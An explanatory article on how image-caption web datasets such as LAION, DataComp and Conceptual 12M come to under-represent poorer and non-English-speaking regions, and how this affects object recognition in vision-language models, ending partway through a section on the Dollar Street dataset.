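# Geographic and Cultural Bias in Image-Caption Training Data and Its Effect on Object Recognition

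## How models learn to name objects from captioned web images

A vision-language model is a program that learns from images paired with text to match, name or describe what an image shows. Most such models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures that software has collected from the web, along with the text that appeared beside them. Nobody labels these pictures by hand. The objects a model can name therefore depend on who puts photographs online, which language they use to describe them, and which photographs remain after filtering. Rich and largely English-speaking countries supply most of the material. This leads to geographic and cultural bias in object recognition, meaning that a model correctly names a stove or a toothbrush more often in photographs from some places and homes than in those from others.

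### From a web page to a training set

Suppose a potter in Kenya sells clay cooking stoves and posts a photograph of one on her website with the Swahili caption "jiko la udongo" (clay stove). The photograph has to get through several steps before a model can learn from it. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) documents these steps for one of the largest public image-caption datasets, which pair images with text found beside them on the web.

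The images and captions come from Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. Software reads the code of each archived page and picks out images that carry alt-text, a short description that screen readers speak aloud and that browsers show when an image fails to load. Most datasets use this alt-text as the caption, and it is often poor. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those that had it carried filler such as "blank". Many site owners write alt-text for search engines rather than for readers. Images without alt-text are excluded, so a potter's photo of her stove is left out if she didn't fill in the field.

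Next, software guesses the language of each caption. Many dataset builders then apply an English-only filter, which keeps only the pairs with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) lists three of the best-known models, CLIP, ALIGN and SigLIP, among those trained on data filtered this way. About half of the web is not in English, according to the figure used in *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The filter discards the photograph along with the Swahili caption, even though nothing is wrong with the photograph.

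Dataset builders handle harmful content differently. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, tried to download about 40 billion images and obtained 16.8 billion usable pairs. They discarded around 19% of these as obscene, explicit or threatening, and blurred the faces in the rest. The LAION team tried to filter out illegal material but only tagged most other offensive content, leaving users to decide whether to remove it. But an outside investigation found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, and LAION withdrew it in December 2023. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes the cleaned version that LAION later released, which has about 5.5 billion pairs.

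The quality filter removes more image-caption pairs than any other step. Usually an existing CLIP model scores how well each image matches its caption, and the filter discards pairs that score below a threshold. Schuhmann and colleagues set the threshold at 0.28 for English captions and, using a multilingual version of CLIP, at 0.26 for the others. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. Much alt-text is junk, so filtering can improve the trained model. When Gadre and colleagues trained a model on all 12.8 billion pairs in their pool, it reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the field's standard test of image classification. With the best-filtered 1.4 billion pairs and the same amount of training, it reached 79.2%. But the filter is itself a model trained on English captions, and a pair unlike anything in its training data can score low even when the caption is accurate. Hong and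 colleagues found that the filter keeps material related to Western countries more often than other material.

Four datasets come up again and again in this research:

- LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English captions, 2.26 billion have captions in other languages, and the rest are too short or odd to assign.
- DataComp is a pool of 12.8 billion pairs for comparing filters, and its main product, DataComp-1B, keeps 1.4 billion pairs with English captions, high CLIP scores and images that resemble those in ImageNet (which themselves come mostly from North America and Western Europe).
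- Conceptual Captions, which Sharma et al. (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, built from heavily cleaned alt-text, is far smaller, at 3.3 million pairs.
- WebLI, a private Google dataset that *PaLI* (2022) introduced, covers 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts in 109 languages.

A model can draw on a multilingual dataset and still train mostly on English data. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used successor to SigLIP that was trained on data from WebLI, a multilingual dataset. The team took 90% of the training pairs from English web pages to protect the model's results on English tests.

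### Contrastive training and zero-shot classification

CLIP set the pattern for most of these models. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-caption pairs by searching for captions that contained any of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list was built around every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so English vocabulary shaped the collection.

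They then trained two networks together. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each caption. All vectors are scaled to length one, and the similarity of an image and a text is the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Models like this, which learn to give matching pairs similar vectors, are called contrastive models.

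Training proceeds in batches, in CLIP's case of 32,768 pairs. The program compares each image with every caption in the batch and converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the sum runs over all captions in the batch, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. Each training step adjusts both encoders to raise $p_{ii}$, the probability of the image's own caption, and lower the probabilities of the other captions. The same calculation also runs from each caption to all the images. SigLIP differs only in its scoring, which treats every image-caption pair as a separate yes-or-no question.

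This procedure places the vector for "stove" close to the vectors of typical pictures captioned "stove", without reference to what a stove is for. If most of those pictures showed enamel boxes with four burners, the word's vector will be close to pictures of such boxes.

A trained contrastive model can classify images without specific training for the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The tester lists the class names, the text encoder turns each name into a vector, and the model chooses the class whose vector is closest to the image vector. For example, a tester could give the model the potter's photograph and three possible labels. The similarity scores in this example are invented, but the probabilities are calculated from them using the formula with a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that Radford and colleagues allowed.

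| Text | Similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a flowerpot" | 0.24 | 88% |
| "A photo of a stove" | 0.22 | 12% |
| "A photo of a religious building" | 0.19 | under 1% |

The model labels the object "flowerpot". The object is round, reddish and unglazed, and its vector lies slightly closer to garden pots than to kitchen appliances. A similarity lead of only 0.02 becomes probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the high probability does not mean the evidence was strong. The model also cannot reject all the labels, because the probabilities must add up to one across those the tester supplied.

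The wording of the labels also affects accuracy. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" class for the machine and another for the bird. Radford and colleagues found that putting "A photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and that averaging over 80 such phrasings added another 3.5 points. Differences in wording may therefore explain why two studies report slightly different numbers for the same model.

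### Chat models

Chat models take images and questions and answer in free text, with no fixed list of labels, but many of them process images with the encoders just described. According to *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026), LLaVA-1.5, an influential open model, joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model through a small two-layer network. The encoder produces vectors for the patches of the image, the connecting network converts them into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model uses these and the question to write its answer. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) lists Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi 2.5 among the chat models that build on SigLIP's method, and versions of SigLIP 2 ranked highest when *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared encoders inside chat models.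 If the encoder represents a clay stove much like a flowerpot, the language model has poor information to work from, though it may still recognize the stove from other clues, such as a cooking pot on top.

Some newer chat models, including Gemma 4 12B and NEO, have no separate encoder and feed pixels almost directly into the language model. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) tested what the encoder contributes by measuring how well models predicted text when given the real image, the same image with its patches shuffled, or a plain grey one. In their small models, the encoder's advantage came almost entirely from using the spatial arrangement of the image, above all to read printed text. This matters more for reading documents than for recognising objects such as stoves. Dropping the encoder also does not end the dependence on web captions. Ge and colleagues trained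 their own encoder-free models partly on Conceptual Captions and its larger successor.

### Three ways the data can fall short

A dataset may contain few images from a place. If it has hardly any photographs from Kenya, it will have few pictures of Kenyan kitchens, shopfronts or roads, and almost any additional pictures from the country would help.

A familiar object may also look different from place to place. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) compares images of stoves captioned in English with images of stoves captioned in other languages, and the two sets have little in common visually. Such data contains plenty of stoves, but adding a million more photographs of enamel cookers would not help a model recognize stoves that look different, even if all the photographs came from Nairobi.

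The remaining problem is that the names of some objects rarely or never appear in the captions. Nguyen and colleagues cite the kiji, Japan's national bird, and the yalı, a traditional Turkish waterside house, which drop out of the data when a filter keeps only the best-scoring English pairs. Cleaning can also delete words outright. Conceptual Captions replaced the names of people and places with general terms, and Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, found no occurrences of "zanzibar" or "mangosteen", a tropical fruit, in it. Their own dataset, which is about four times as large and keeps place names, contains "zanzibar" 1,138 times and "mangosteen" 212 times.

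A test's label list can have the same gap. Someone has to decide which English class a jiko belongs to, and if no class fits, the model loses a point whatever it has learned. This error reflects the list at least as much as the model, and new photographs won't fix it.

### Country, culture and income

Country is easier to record than income or culture, and researchers often use it as a proxy for both, but it is a poor one. A well-off household in Nairobi may cook on the same induction hob as one in Oslo, while a poorer household an hour away uses charcoal. Cultures extend across borders, and one country can contain several. The language of a caption is only a rough guide to culture, because people write Swahili in several countries and many Kenyans write online in English.

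Some errors have little to do with household income. Pouget and colleagues show that a SigLIP model trained on English captions mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. For household goods, the effects of region and income are harder to separate because low incomes are more common in some regions, so a gap between regions may partly be a gap between rich and poor. Whether a test can separate them depends largely on what it records. Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household items, gives the country and monthly income of each home. GeoDE, a test set of 61,940 commissioned photographs of 40 kinds of object, is balanced across six world regions and was built to compare regions, not incomes.

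### Measuring accuracy and gaps

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose correct class is the model's first guess. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct class is among its first five guesses. If a model shown a clay stove ranks "flowerpot" first and "stove" second, the result counts as an error for top-1 and a success for top-5. The two scores can differ widely. The best CLIP model of 2021 scored 76.2% top-1 and 95% top-5 on ImageNet. Top-5 is the more lenient measure for photographs of real homes, where a stove may appear alongside a pot, a table and a child.

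The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between two groups of images, such as two regions or two income groups. Worst-region accuracy is the accuracy in whichever region the model does worst. Both are necessary because an average can improve while the gap grows. Take a test with equally many photographs from high-income and low-income homes:

| | High-income homes | Low-income homes | Average | Gap |
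|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 50% | 65% | 30 points |
| New model | 88% | 52% | 70% | 36 points |

The new model serves both groups better, but the gap between them has grown. Looking only at the gap can also mislead, because it shrinks when results get worse for the better-served group.

This happens in practice, though less dramatically. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs with the same computing budget. For their largest model, going from 1 to 10 billion pairs raised zero-shot accuracy on Dollar Street from 50.0% to 51.4%, while the disparity between income groups rose from 32.2 to 33.0 points. At 100 billion pairs, accuracy reached 52.6% and the disparity fell to 32.1 points. The disparity stayed above 30 points at every size, which is a firmer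 finding than changes of less than a point in either direction.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Linking captioned web images to recognition errors takes several types of study. Counts of the training data show where the images come from, but not whether the imbalance harms recognition. Tests on photographs from around the world show whether accuracy differs by region or income. They don't establish the cause, because the photographs also differ in light, clutter and camera. Researchers can investigate whether unusual-looking objects, poor pictures or ill-fitting labels caused the errors by examining them image by image. They can also use tests on rare and regional objects to check whether a model has learned the objects and their names at all.

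Showing that the training data cause a gap requires changing the data, holding everything else fixed and retraining the model. Few groups can afford to do this with billions of image-caption pairs. Attempted corrections (added images, better prompts, further training on a small set) cost less and address the more practical question of how far an existing model can improve without being retrained from scratch.

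## Counting where the training images come from

Image-caption datasets store each picture's web address and the text found beside it, but not where it was taken. To count the images by country, researchers have to infer the location from clues such as location data on a photo-sharing site, a place name in the caption, the caption's language, or the country code in the web address. These clues don't measure quite the same thing, so two careful counts can disagree about which country has the most images.

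### Early audits of labelled photographs

The earliest counts covered smaller collections with hand-checked labels. ImageNet held about 14 million images by 2011, and Open Images, from 2016, lists about 9 million photographs with Creative Commons licences. In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues used surrounding text and web-address metadata to assign these images to countries. Of the Open Images photographs they could place, more than 32% came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. Only 1% came from China and 2% from India. In ImageNet, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

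The team could identify where only about 2 million of the 9 million Open Images photographs were taken, and a smaller part of ImageNet. The rest may come from a different mix of countries, but the difference is unlikely to be large enough to make up for India's underrepresentation. For India's share of Open Images to match its roughly 18% share of the world's population, more than a fifth of the 7 million unlocated photographs would have to be from India, compared with 2% of the located ones.

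Shankar's team also looked for effects on recognition. They asked crowd workers in Hyderabad to find web images of subjects such as bridegrooms from communities the workers identified with. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. A second classifier, trained on Open Images, recognised American bridegrooms with consistently high confidence, but its scores for bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. This evidence is only preliminary because the workers relied on web search, which itself uses image classifiers to choose its results.

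Two years later DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, mapped the origins of pictures in ImageNet, Open Images and COCO, another standard collection of photographs. All three datasets appeared to have few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. The locations came from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that was the source of many of the pictures, so the maps cover only those pictures and partly reflect who used the site. They also come without percentages. The team suggested that the uneven coverage was a likely reason for the errors it had found when testing commercial recognition services on household photographs.

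DeVries and colleagues suspected that using English to collect images was a second cause. Makers of such datasets usually searched for photographs tagged with words from a list of English nouns, so a picture tagged only in Hindi would never turn up. Some household items and styles of clothing have no English name to search for, and even an exact translation can return different pictures. When the team searched Flickr for the same nouns in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different. They published only a handful of these searches, which illustrate the problem but don't measure its extent.

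### Reading a country from a caption

Most images in the web-scale datasets have no Flickr record, but all have captions. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used the captions for the most thorough count so far. They chose 20 common words: house, apartment, bedroom, kitchen, toilet, living room, office, hotel, shop, mountain, hill, lake, beach, island, valley, car, road, jewelry, wedding dress and flag. They avoided broad categories such as food and festivals, which take different forms in different cultures. For each word, they collected up to a million images with English captions from each of three datasets: the English part of Re-LAION (the cleaned version of LAION-5B), DataComp-1B and Conceptual 12M.

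One of the captions reads "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary". It goes through four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, reads the caption and picks out the main place name, in this case Calgary. If the caption names no place, or only a continent or a vague region such as the Caribbean, the model answers "no".
2. A program looks up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a public database of place names and the countries they belong to.
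3. The language model reads the caption again along with these matches and names the country, Canada.
4. A classifier checks whether the picture contains a kitchen. If it doesn't, the program discards the pair.

The language model is there to deal with ambiguous place names. Cambridge is a city in both Britain and the United States, and "buffalo" may be a city or an animal. Simple string matching, which looks for any word that appears in a list of places, can't tell these apart. The picture check is necessary because a caption about a house may accompany a portrait of the people who live in it.

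The team tested the first three steps on captions whose countries it already knew. Precision is the share of the method's country labels that were correct, and recall is the share of the true country labels that the method found.

| Test captions | String matching: precision, recall | Chosen method: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real LAION captions, labelled by hand | 0.90, 0.28 | 0.91, 0.93 |
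| About 57,000 captions with a GeoNames place inserted | 0.24, 0.80 | 0.97, 0.91 |
| 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies | 0.13, 0.81 | 0.95, 0.91 |

The second test is somewhat easy because the method uses the same database that supplies the correct answers. The third is more important because a method that missed towns in Botswana or Tajikistan would produce the imbalance it was supposed to measure. This method did nearly as well on those towns as on places in general.

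For the picture check, the team paid crowd workers to judge about 600 images per word, with three people judging each image. They used these judgements to train a small classifier on CLIP's image vectors. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for CLIP alone. The classifier still mostly performed well on images from five countries left out of its training set, but its score for toilets fell from 0.93 to 0.75. A check built on CLIP may be more likely to reject a real kitchen or toilet that looks unfamiliar, which would make poorly represented countries seem slightly rarer in the data than they are.

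### Shares by country and language

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the English captions that named a place. Africa, home to nearly a fifth of the world's people, accounted for 3.8%, and South America for 1.8%. Basu and colleagues repeated the count for Re-LAION captions in four other languages, after machine-translating them into English. The table gives each continent's percentage of the captions that name a place, averaged over the words.

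| | Re-LAION, English | DataComp-1B | Conceptual 12M | Spanish | Greek | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 | 20.2 | 14.7 | 2.8 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 | 47.4 | 10.3 | 3.0 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 70.4 | 92.6 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
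| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The three English datasets share 12 of their 15 most frequent countries, and each dataset's top 15 account for 70.8% to 77.2% of its captions that name a place. Different teams built the datasets, and Conceptual 12M did not come from the same web archive as the other two, so the imbalance probably has more to do with the English-language web than with any one team's choices.

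Captions in the other languages mostly add images from places where people speak those languages. Spanish captions raise South America's share from under 2% to 26.4%, so an English-only filter removes most of the images available on the web from that continent. None of the four languages raises Africa's share. None is widely spoken there, so we can't tell from the study whether Swahili, Hausa or Arabic captions would raise it as Spanish captions do for South America. The Hindi figures are less reliable than the rest because only five of the 20 words had enough Hindi captions to count.

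A country's share of the images follows the size of its economy. Across the three English datasets, the correlation with gross domestic product (GDP) was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlations with population and with the number of internet users were much weaker, at 0.26 and 0.34 in Re-LAION. The one exception was the word "house", for which the correlation with GDP was only 0.28. Europe supplied 60.8% of the house captions that named a place, and North America supplied 22.0%.

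Using a different method on five image-text datasets, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, found much the same relation with GDP, with an average correlation of 0.78. They also checked whether the language of the text explains it. In a sample of images and text from English Wikipedia, the United States had 20.0% of the country references. In a balanced sample from the French, German, Spanish and Japanese editions, it had only 8.5%, but the world's ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5%. Adding these languages shifted references from one rich country to several others. Nayeem and Rafiei treat the link with GDP as descriptive, not causal, which seems right because larger economies also have more shops, hotels, estate agents and news sites, any of which could be the reason captioned pictures are put online.

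### Comparing a country's share with the real world

A small share isn't necessarily an unfair one. A landlocked country should have few beach photographs, and a country with few cars will have few pictures of them. Basu and colleagues therefore divided each country's share of the captions for a word by its share of the real thing:

$$q = \frac{\text{country's share of the captions}}{\text{country's share in the real world}}$$

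They called a country over-represented if $q$ was at least 1.5, and under-represented if $q$ was below 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

Suppose an invented country, Lorvia, has 2% of the world's households and 0.5% of the world's cars. The datasets contain 400,000 house captions that name a place, and 3,200 of these, or 0.8%, belong to Lorvia. Lorvia's share of the car captions is also 0.8%.

| | Share of captions | Real-world share | $q$ | Result |
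|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.4 | under-represented |
| Cars | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.6 | over-represented |

The same share of captions leads to opposite results because Lorvia has many homes and few cars. Lorvia would need at least 5,334 house captions to stop being under-represented, and 12,000 to become over-represented. The results also depend on the threshold of 1.5. Earlier research on language models used 3, and with that value neither of Lorvia's results would count as under- or over-representation.

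The team could find real-world figures for eight of the 20 words. In the English part of Re-LAION, an average of 33.8% of countries were under-represented and 32.4% over-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

The averages should be read with some caution because the eight real-world measures differ in quality. The number of households is a sensible measure for houses, and by that measure 47.5% of countries had too few captions and only 14.5% had too many. For mountains, the team used a country's average elevation, which is a poor indicator of how many mountains it has. For jewelry, they used annual exports. If a few countries dominate that trade, all the others have tiny real-world shares, and a few captions are enough to make them over-represented. This may be why 70.8% of countries were over-represented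 in jewelry. The test also gives Haiti the same weight as India, so the percentages don't show how many people live in under-represented countries.

### Many images, little variety

A country could have few pictures that still cover a wide range of kitchens or roads, or many pictures of much the same thing. To measure variety, Basu and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different images a set contains. A program compares the CLIP vectors of all $N$ images in the set, arranges the similarities in a table, divides the table by $N$ and calculates its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, numbers that describe how the images cluster. The score is

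$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score for 100 images ranges from 1, if they are all identical, to 100, if no two have anything in common. Suppose 50 are copies of one photograph and 50 are copies of another that is completely unlike it. The nonzero eigenvalues are then 0.5 and 0.5, and the score is 2. With 80 copies of one and 20 of the other, the score drops to about 1.65 because one photograph makes up most of the set.

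Countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the correlation was only moderate, averaging 0.54 in Re-LAION and 0.67 in DataComp-1B. Norway had 715 road images and a variety score of 8.8, while Mexico had 274 and a score of 14.0. The Norwegian images mostly show roads through mountain scenery, while the Mexican ones also show people, cars, police and migrants.

That difference shows a weakness of the measure. News photographs from a Mexican street raise the score without necessarily showing more kinds of road. The score also relies on CLIP's vectors, so it treats two unfamiliar kitchens as nearly the same if CLIP does. And the team calculated scores only where a country had more than 100 images for a word, which excludes the countries with the fewest images. Morocco narrowly passed that threshold for kitchens. The Re-LAION sample contained 144 Moroccan kitchens and 30,818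 American ones, a ratio of more than 200 to 1 between countries whose populations differ by about 9 to 1.

### Why another count puts China first

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found a very different order in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is an older, smaller relative of LAION-5B with English captions, and the team could still download about 376 million of its pairs. The study is mainly about how the dataset depicts people, but the team also counted mentions of countries by using a program to search every caption for a country's name, the matching adjective ("France" or "French") or a common synonym such as "Holland". The last column of the table is calculated from these counts.

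| Country | Rank | Matching images | Of these, images with a detected person | Share with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 1,779,961 | 421,725 | 24% |
| France | 2 | 1,713,622 | 469,266 | 27% |
| United States | 3 | 1,674,653 | 603,457 | 36% |
| India | 4 | 1,591,710 | 601,939 | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 662,397 | 244,353 | 37% |

Basu and colleagues rank the United States and the United Kingdom highest in all three of their English datasets. LAION-400M and Re-LAION both consist of image-caption pairs from Common Crawl that passed a CLIP filter, so such a large difference in their content would be surprising. The counting methods differ much more than the datasets do. No one has run both methods on the same captions, so the following explanations are inferences.

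The word "china" also means porcelain. If the matching ignored capital letters, pictures of bone china teacups would count for China. "French" has a similar problem with French doors, French bulldogs and French presses. The low share of images with people is consistent with this explanation, since product photographs seldom show anyone. So is the change in ranking when Girrbach and colleagues counted only images with a person in them, which moved the United States to first place and China down to fourth. But pictures of temples and landscapes have no people either, and a product page may say "made in China" and mean the country.

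Missing country names, unlike porcelain, might explain why the United Kingdom comes eleventh in one count and second in the other. People writing for a local audience often name a town but not the country, and a program that looks only for country names will miss their captions. Basu's team printed ten example captions that name a place. One mentions an American flag. The other nine refer to places such as Calgary, Toulouse, Vadodara and Copacabana Beach without naming a country, so the program would miss all nine. Ten hand-picked examples aren't a representative sample, but they show how much such a search could miss. The loss would probably be greatest for countries whose people write most of the English captions, because someone selling a house in Ohio has no reason to add that Ohio is in the United States.

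The choice of captions also matters. Girrbach's team counted captions on every subject, while Basu's team looked at 20 words, several of which (house, apartment, hotel) are common in property and travel ads. A different list could change the order of the regions, since Asia leads for jewelry, with 39.6%.

The count by Nayeem and Rafiei falls between these two methods. It uses string matching, but its list includes capitals and some other cities as well as country names and adjectives. The United States came first in four of five datasets, with shares from 13.55% in DataComp-1B to 21.18% in RedCaps, a collection of captioned pictures from Reddit. In the fifth, Conceptual 12M, Iceland came first with 10.24%, ahead of the United States with 9.99%. Iceland has about 400,000 inhabitants, and even its popularity with photographers hardly explains a tenth of the dataset's country references, so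 a false match is more likely. Iceland's two-letter country code, "IS", is also one of the most common words in English and may have caused the result, but this explanation is a guess.

An exact rank or percentage from any of these counts is therefore weak evidence. The evidence for the broad pattern is much stronger, because all three methods show that rich countries dominate, even though their errors differ. Girrbach's team ranked China first but also found Africa, South America and South-East Asia under-represented relative to their populations.

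### What the quality filter removes

The LAION and DataComp-1B counts were made after filtering, so they combine the web's imbalance with any that the filter added. Hong and colleagues separated the two by comparing the data before and after filtering. They took 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, scored them with CLIP and kept the best-scoring 30%, as the makers of DataComp had done. They then calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that the filter kept.

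In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, and 48% of those passed. From these figures and the overall pass rate of 30% one can work out what happened to the rest:

| Caption language | Share before filtering | Pass rate | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.5% | 48% | about 57% |
| All others | 64.5% | about 20% | about 43% |

The filter has no rule about language, but it turns English from a minority into a majority. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest pass rates. The team suggests that these languages may benefit from their similarity to English, since CLIP learned from English captions. In general, the rarer a language was in the pool, the larger the share of it the filter removed. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for this pattern, in which groups that start with little data lose a larger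 share of it.

Web addresses gave a similar result. Among domains with at least 10,000 pairs, the highest pass rates were mainly for Western country codes and the lowest mainly for non-Western ones. The team also traced about 770,000 pairs to the countries where the websites' servers were located. Most were in the United States, and pairs from servers in Western countries passed more often. Server location is a poor clue to where a site comes from, because a Kenyan business can rent space on a machine in Virginia, and some sites load from whichever server is nearest to the visitor. Country codes are also limited, since a site ending in ".com" could come from anywhere.

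Language explains much of the difference but perhaps not all. When Hong's team repeated the analysis with English text only, the gap between Western and non-Western countries shrank, though it remained in some comparisons. This doesn't prove that CLIP gives a good picture a lower score because it comes from Lagos. Website owners in some countries may write more careful alt-text, which would justify higher scores for their image-text pairs. Stock photo sites, which depend on accurate descriptions, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website. Separating these explanations would require comparing equally accurate captions from different countries, which the team left to later work.

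However, the CLIP filter can't be the main source of the imbalance, because Conceptual 12M was built without one and its shares for Africa and South America are almost the same as those in the two filtered datasets. The web pages and the preference for English seem to cause most of the imbalance before any CLIP filtering.

### Captions that name no place

All of the caption counts leave out captions without a place name, which are the majority. Basu and colleagues could not assign a country to 55.1% of the English captions they studied in Re-LAION, 57.6% in DataComp-1B and 58.0% in Conceptual 12M. The share depends heavily on the subject. In Re-LAION it was 16.8% for hotels and 19.8% for flags, but 66.8% for cars, 83.0% for kitchens and 87.9% for toilets. The counts are therefore weakest for ordinary household things, which are likely to differ most between rich and poor homes.

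Captions that name a place may not be typical of the rest. Businesses such as hotels or a countertop supplier in Calgary name their location to attract customers. People who photograph their own kitchens have less reason to mention the city, unless the place is the point of the picture, as it is for a traveller or a reporter. No one has measured how this habit varies between countries, and it could change the results considerably. If people in Lorvia name a place in their house captions half as often as people elsewhere, the country's 0.8% of the located captions would correspond to about 1.6% of all house captions. Its ratio to the real world would rise from 0.4 to about 0.8, and it would no longer count as under-represented. If Lorvians name places twice as often as others, the country would be even more under-represented than it appears.

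This kind of error could raise or lower a single country's count, but it is less likely to explain the continental totals. Of the kitchen captions that name a place, 57.2% name one in North America, 1.7% in Africa and 0.2% in South America. For Africa to match North America, the ratio of captions that omit the place to captions that name it would have to be more than 30 times as high for Africa as for North America. Across all kitchen captions, about 83% omit the place.

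Geo-localisation, which predicts a photograph's location from the image itself, could be a way around the problem. Basu's team tried two existing programs on images whose captions gave a location. The better one named the right country for 60% of hill images but only 20% of kitchen images and 19% of toilet images. Many such programs learn from street scenes, and indoor photographs give them few clues. Large commercial models may do better, but the team could not afford to run them on millions of images, and nobody could check their answers for images without known locations.

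Even a correct place name shows only what the caption is about. Nayeem and Rafiei stress that their country shares describe references in text, not where the photographs or their authors came from. A caption about a Moroccan lamp may accompany a picture from a shop in Manchester, and a British tourist may have taken and described a photograph of a market in Marrakesh.

Outsiders can't count the captions in private collections such as WebLI. A low count for a place also needn't lead to errors. If kettles look alike in Ohio and Morocco, a model trained on thousands of American kettles may recognise Moroccan ones well.

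## Household photographs sorted by income: Dollar Street

Researchers need photographs of known origin to test whether a model recognises objects from different places. Many use Dollar Street, which lists the country and monthly income of each home photographed. For example, it includes stoves from Burundi and Denmark, so researchers can check whether a model recognises both.

### How photographers recorded the homes

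Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, created Dollar Street to show how people live at different incomes. *The Dollar Street Dataset*, by Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, describes how the photographs were collected. Gapminder used health and population surveys to decide what kinds of families to look for, then sent professional and volunteer photographers to find them. A photographer usually approached a family with a local helper, who also asked about the family's income and spending. The photographer then spent up to a day in the home, working through a list of up to 289 topics, such as "toothbrush", "stove" and "front door". The families signed consent forms and received a small gift, such as a family portrait, but no money.

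Dollar Street's topic tags describe what an object is used for, so the object in the picture doesn't always match the tag. If a family cleans its teeth with its fingers, a photograph of a hand can have the tag "toothbrush".

Some later studies describe the process differently. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, write that household members took and labelled the pictures. Gapminder helped Gaviria Rojas's team prepare the data, so the team's account is probably right. The difference matters because families would have used their own names for things, whereas Gapminder applied one list of topics everywhere.

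The "income" of a home on Dollar Street is an estimate of how much each adult in it consumes, based on what the family reports and including the value of any food it grows for itself. Gapminder divides the total by the number of "adult equivalents", since children consume less, and converts the result to US dollars adjusted for local prices. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) reports that the estimate covers a year and uses a standard OECD scale, which counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3. A couple with three young children counts as 2.4 adults, so if the family consumes $480 worth of goods a month, including its own rice, Dollar Street lists it at $200. These self-reported figures are good enough to distinguish a $50 home from a $3,500 one, but too rough to distinguish $200 from $220.

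Researchers have used two main versions of the collection:

| | 2019 research copy | 2022 release |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 264 | 404 |
| Countries | 54 | 63 |
| Topics | 135 | 289 |
| Images | 20,455 in the 117 topics tested | 38,479 |

MLCommons, a non-profit organisation, published the 2022 release. Its curators left out some homes whose consent forms predated newer privacy laws, so the release may lack some pictures that were in the 2019 copy. Monthly incomes range from $26.99 to $19,671, with a median of $685. Asia supplies 17,080 images, the Americas 7,702, Africa 7,516 and Europe 6,181. Image counts per country range from 4,704 for India to 52 for Somalia and 45 for Canada.

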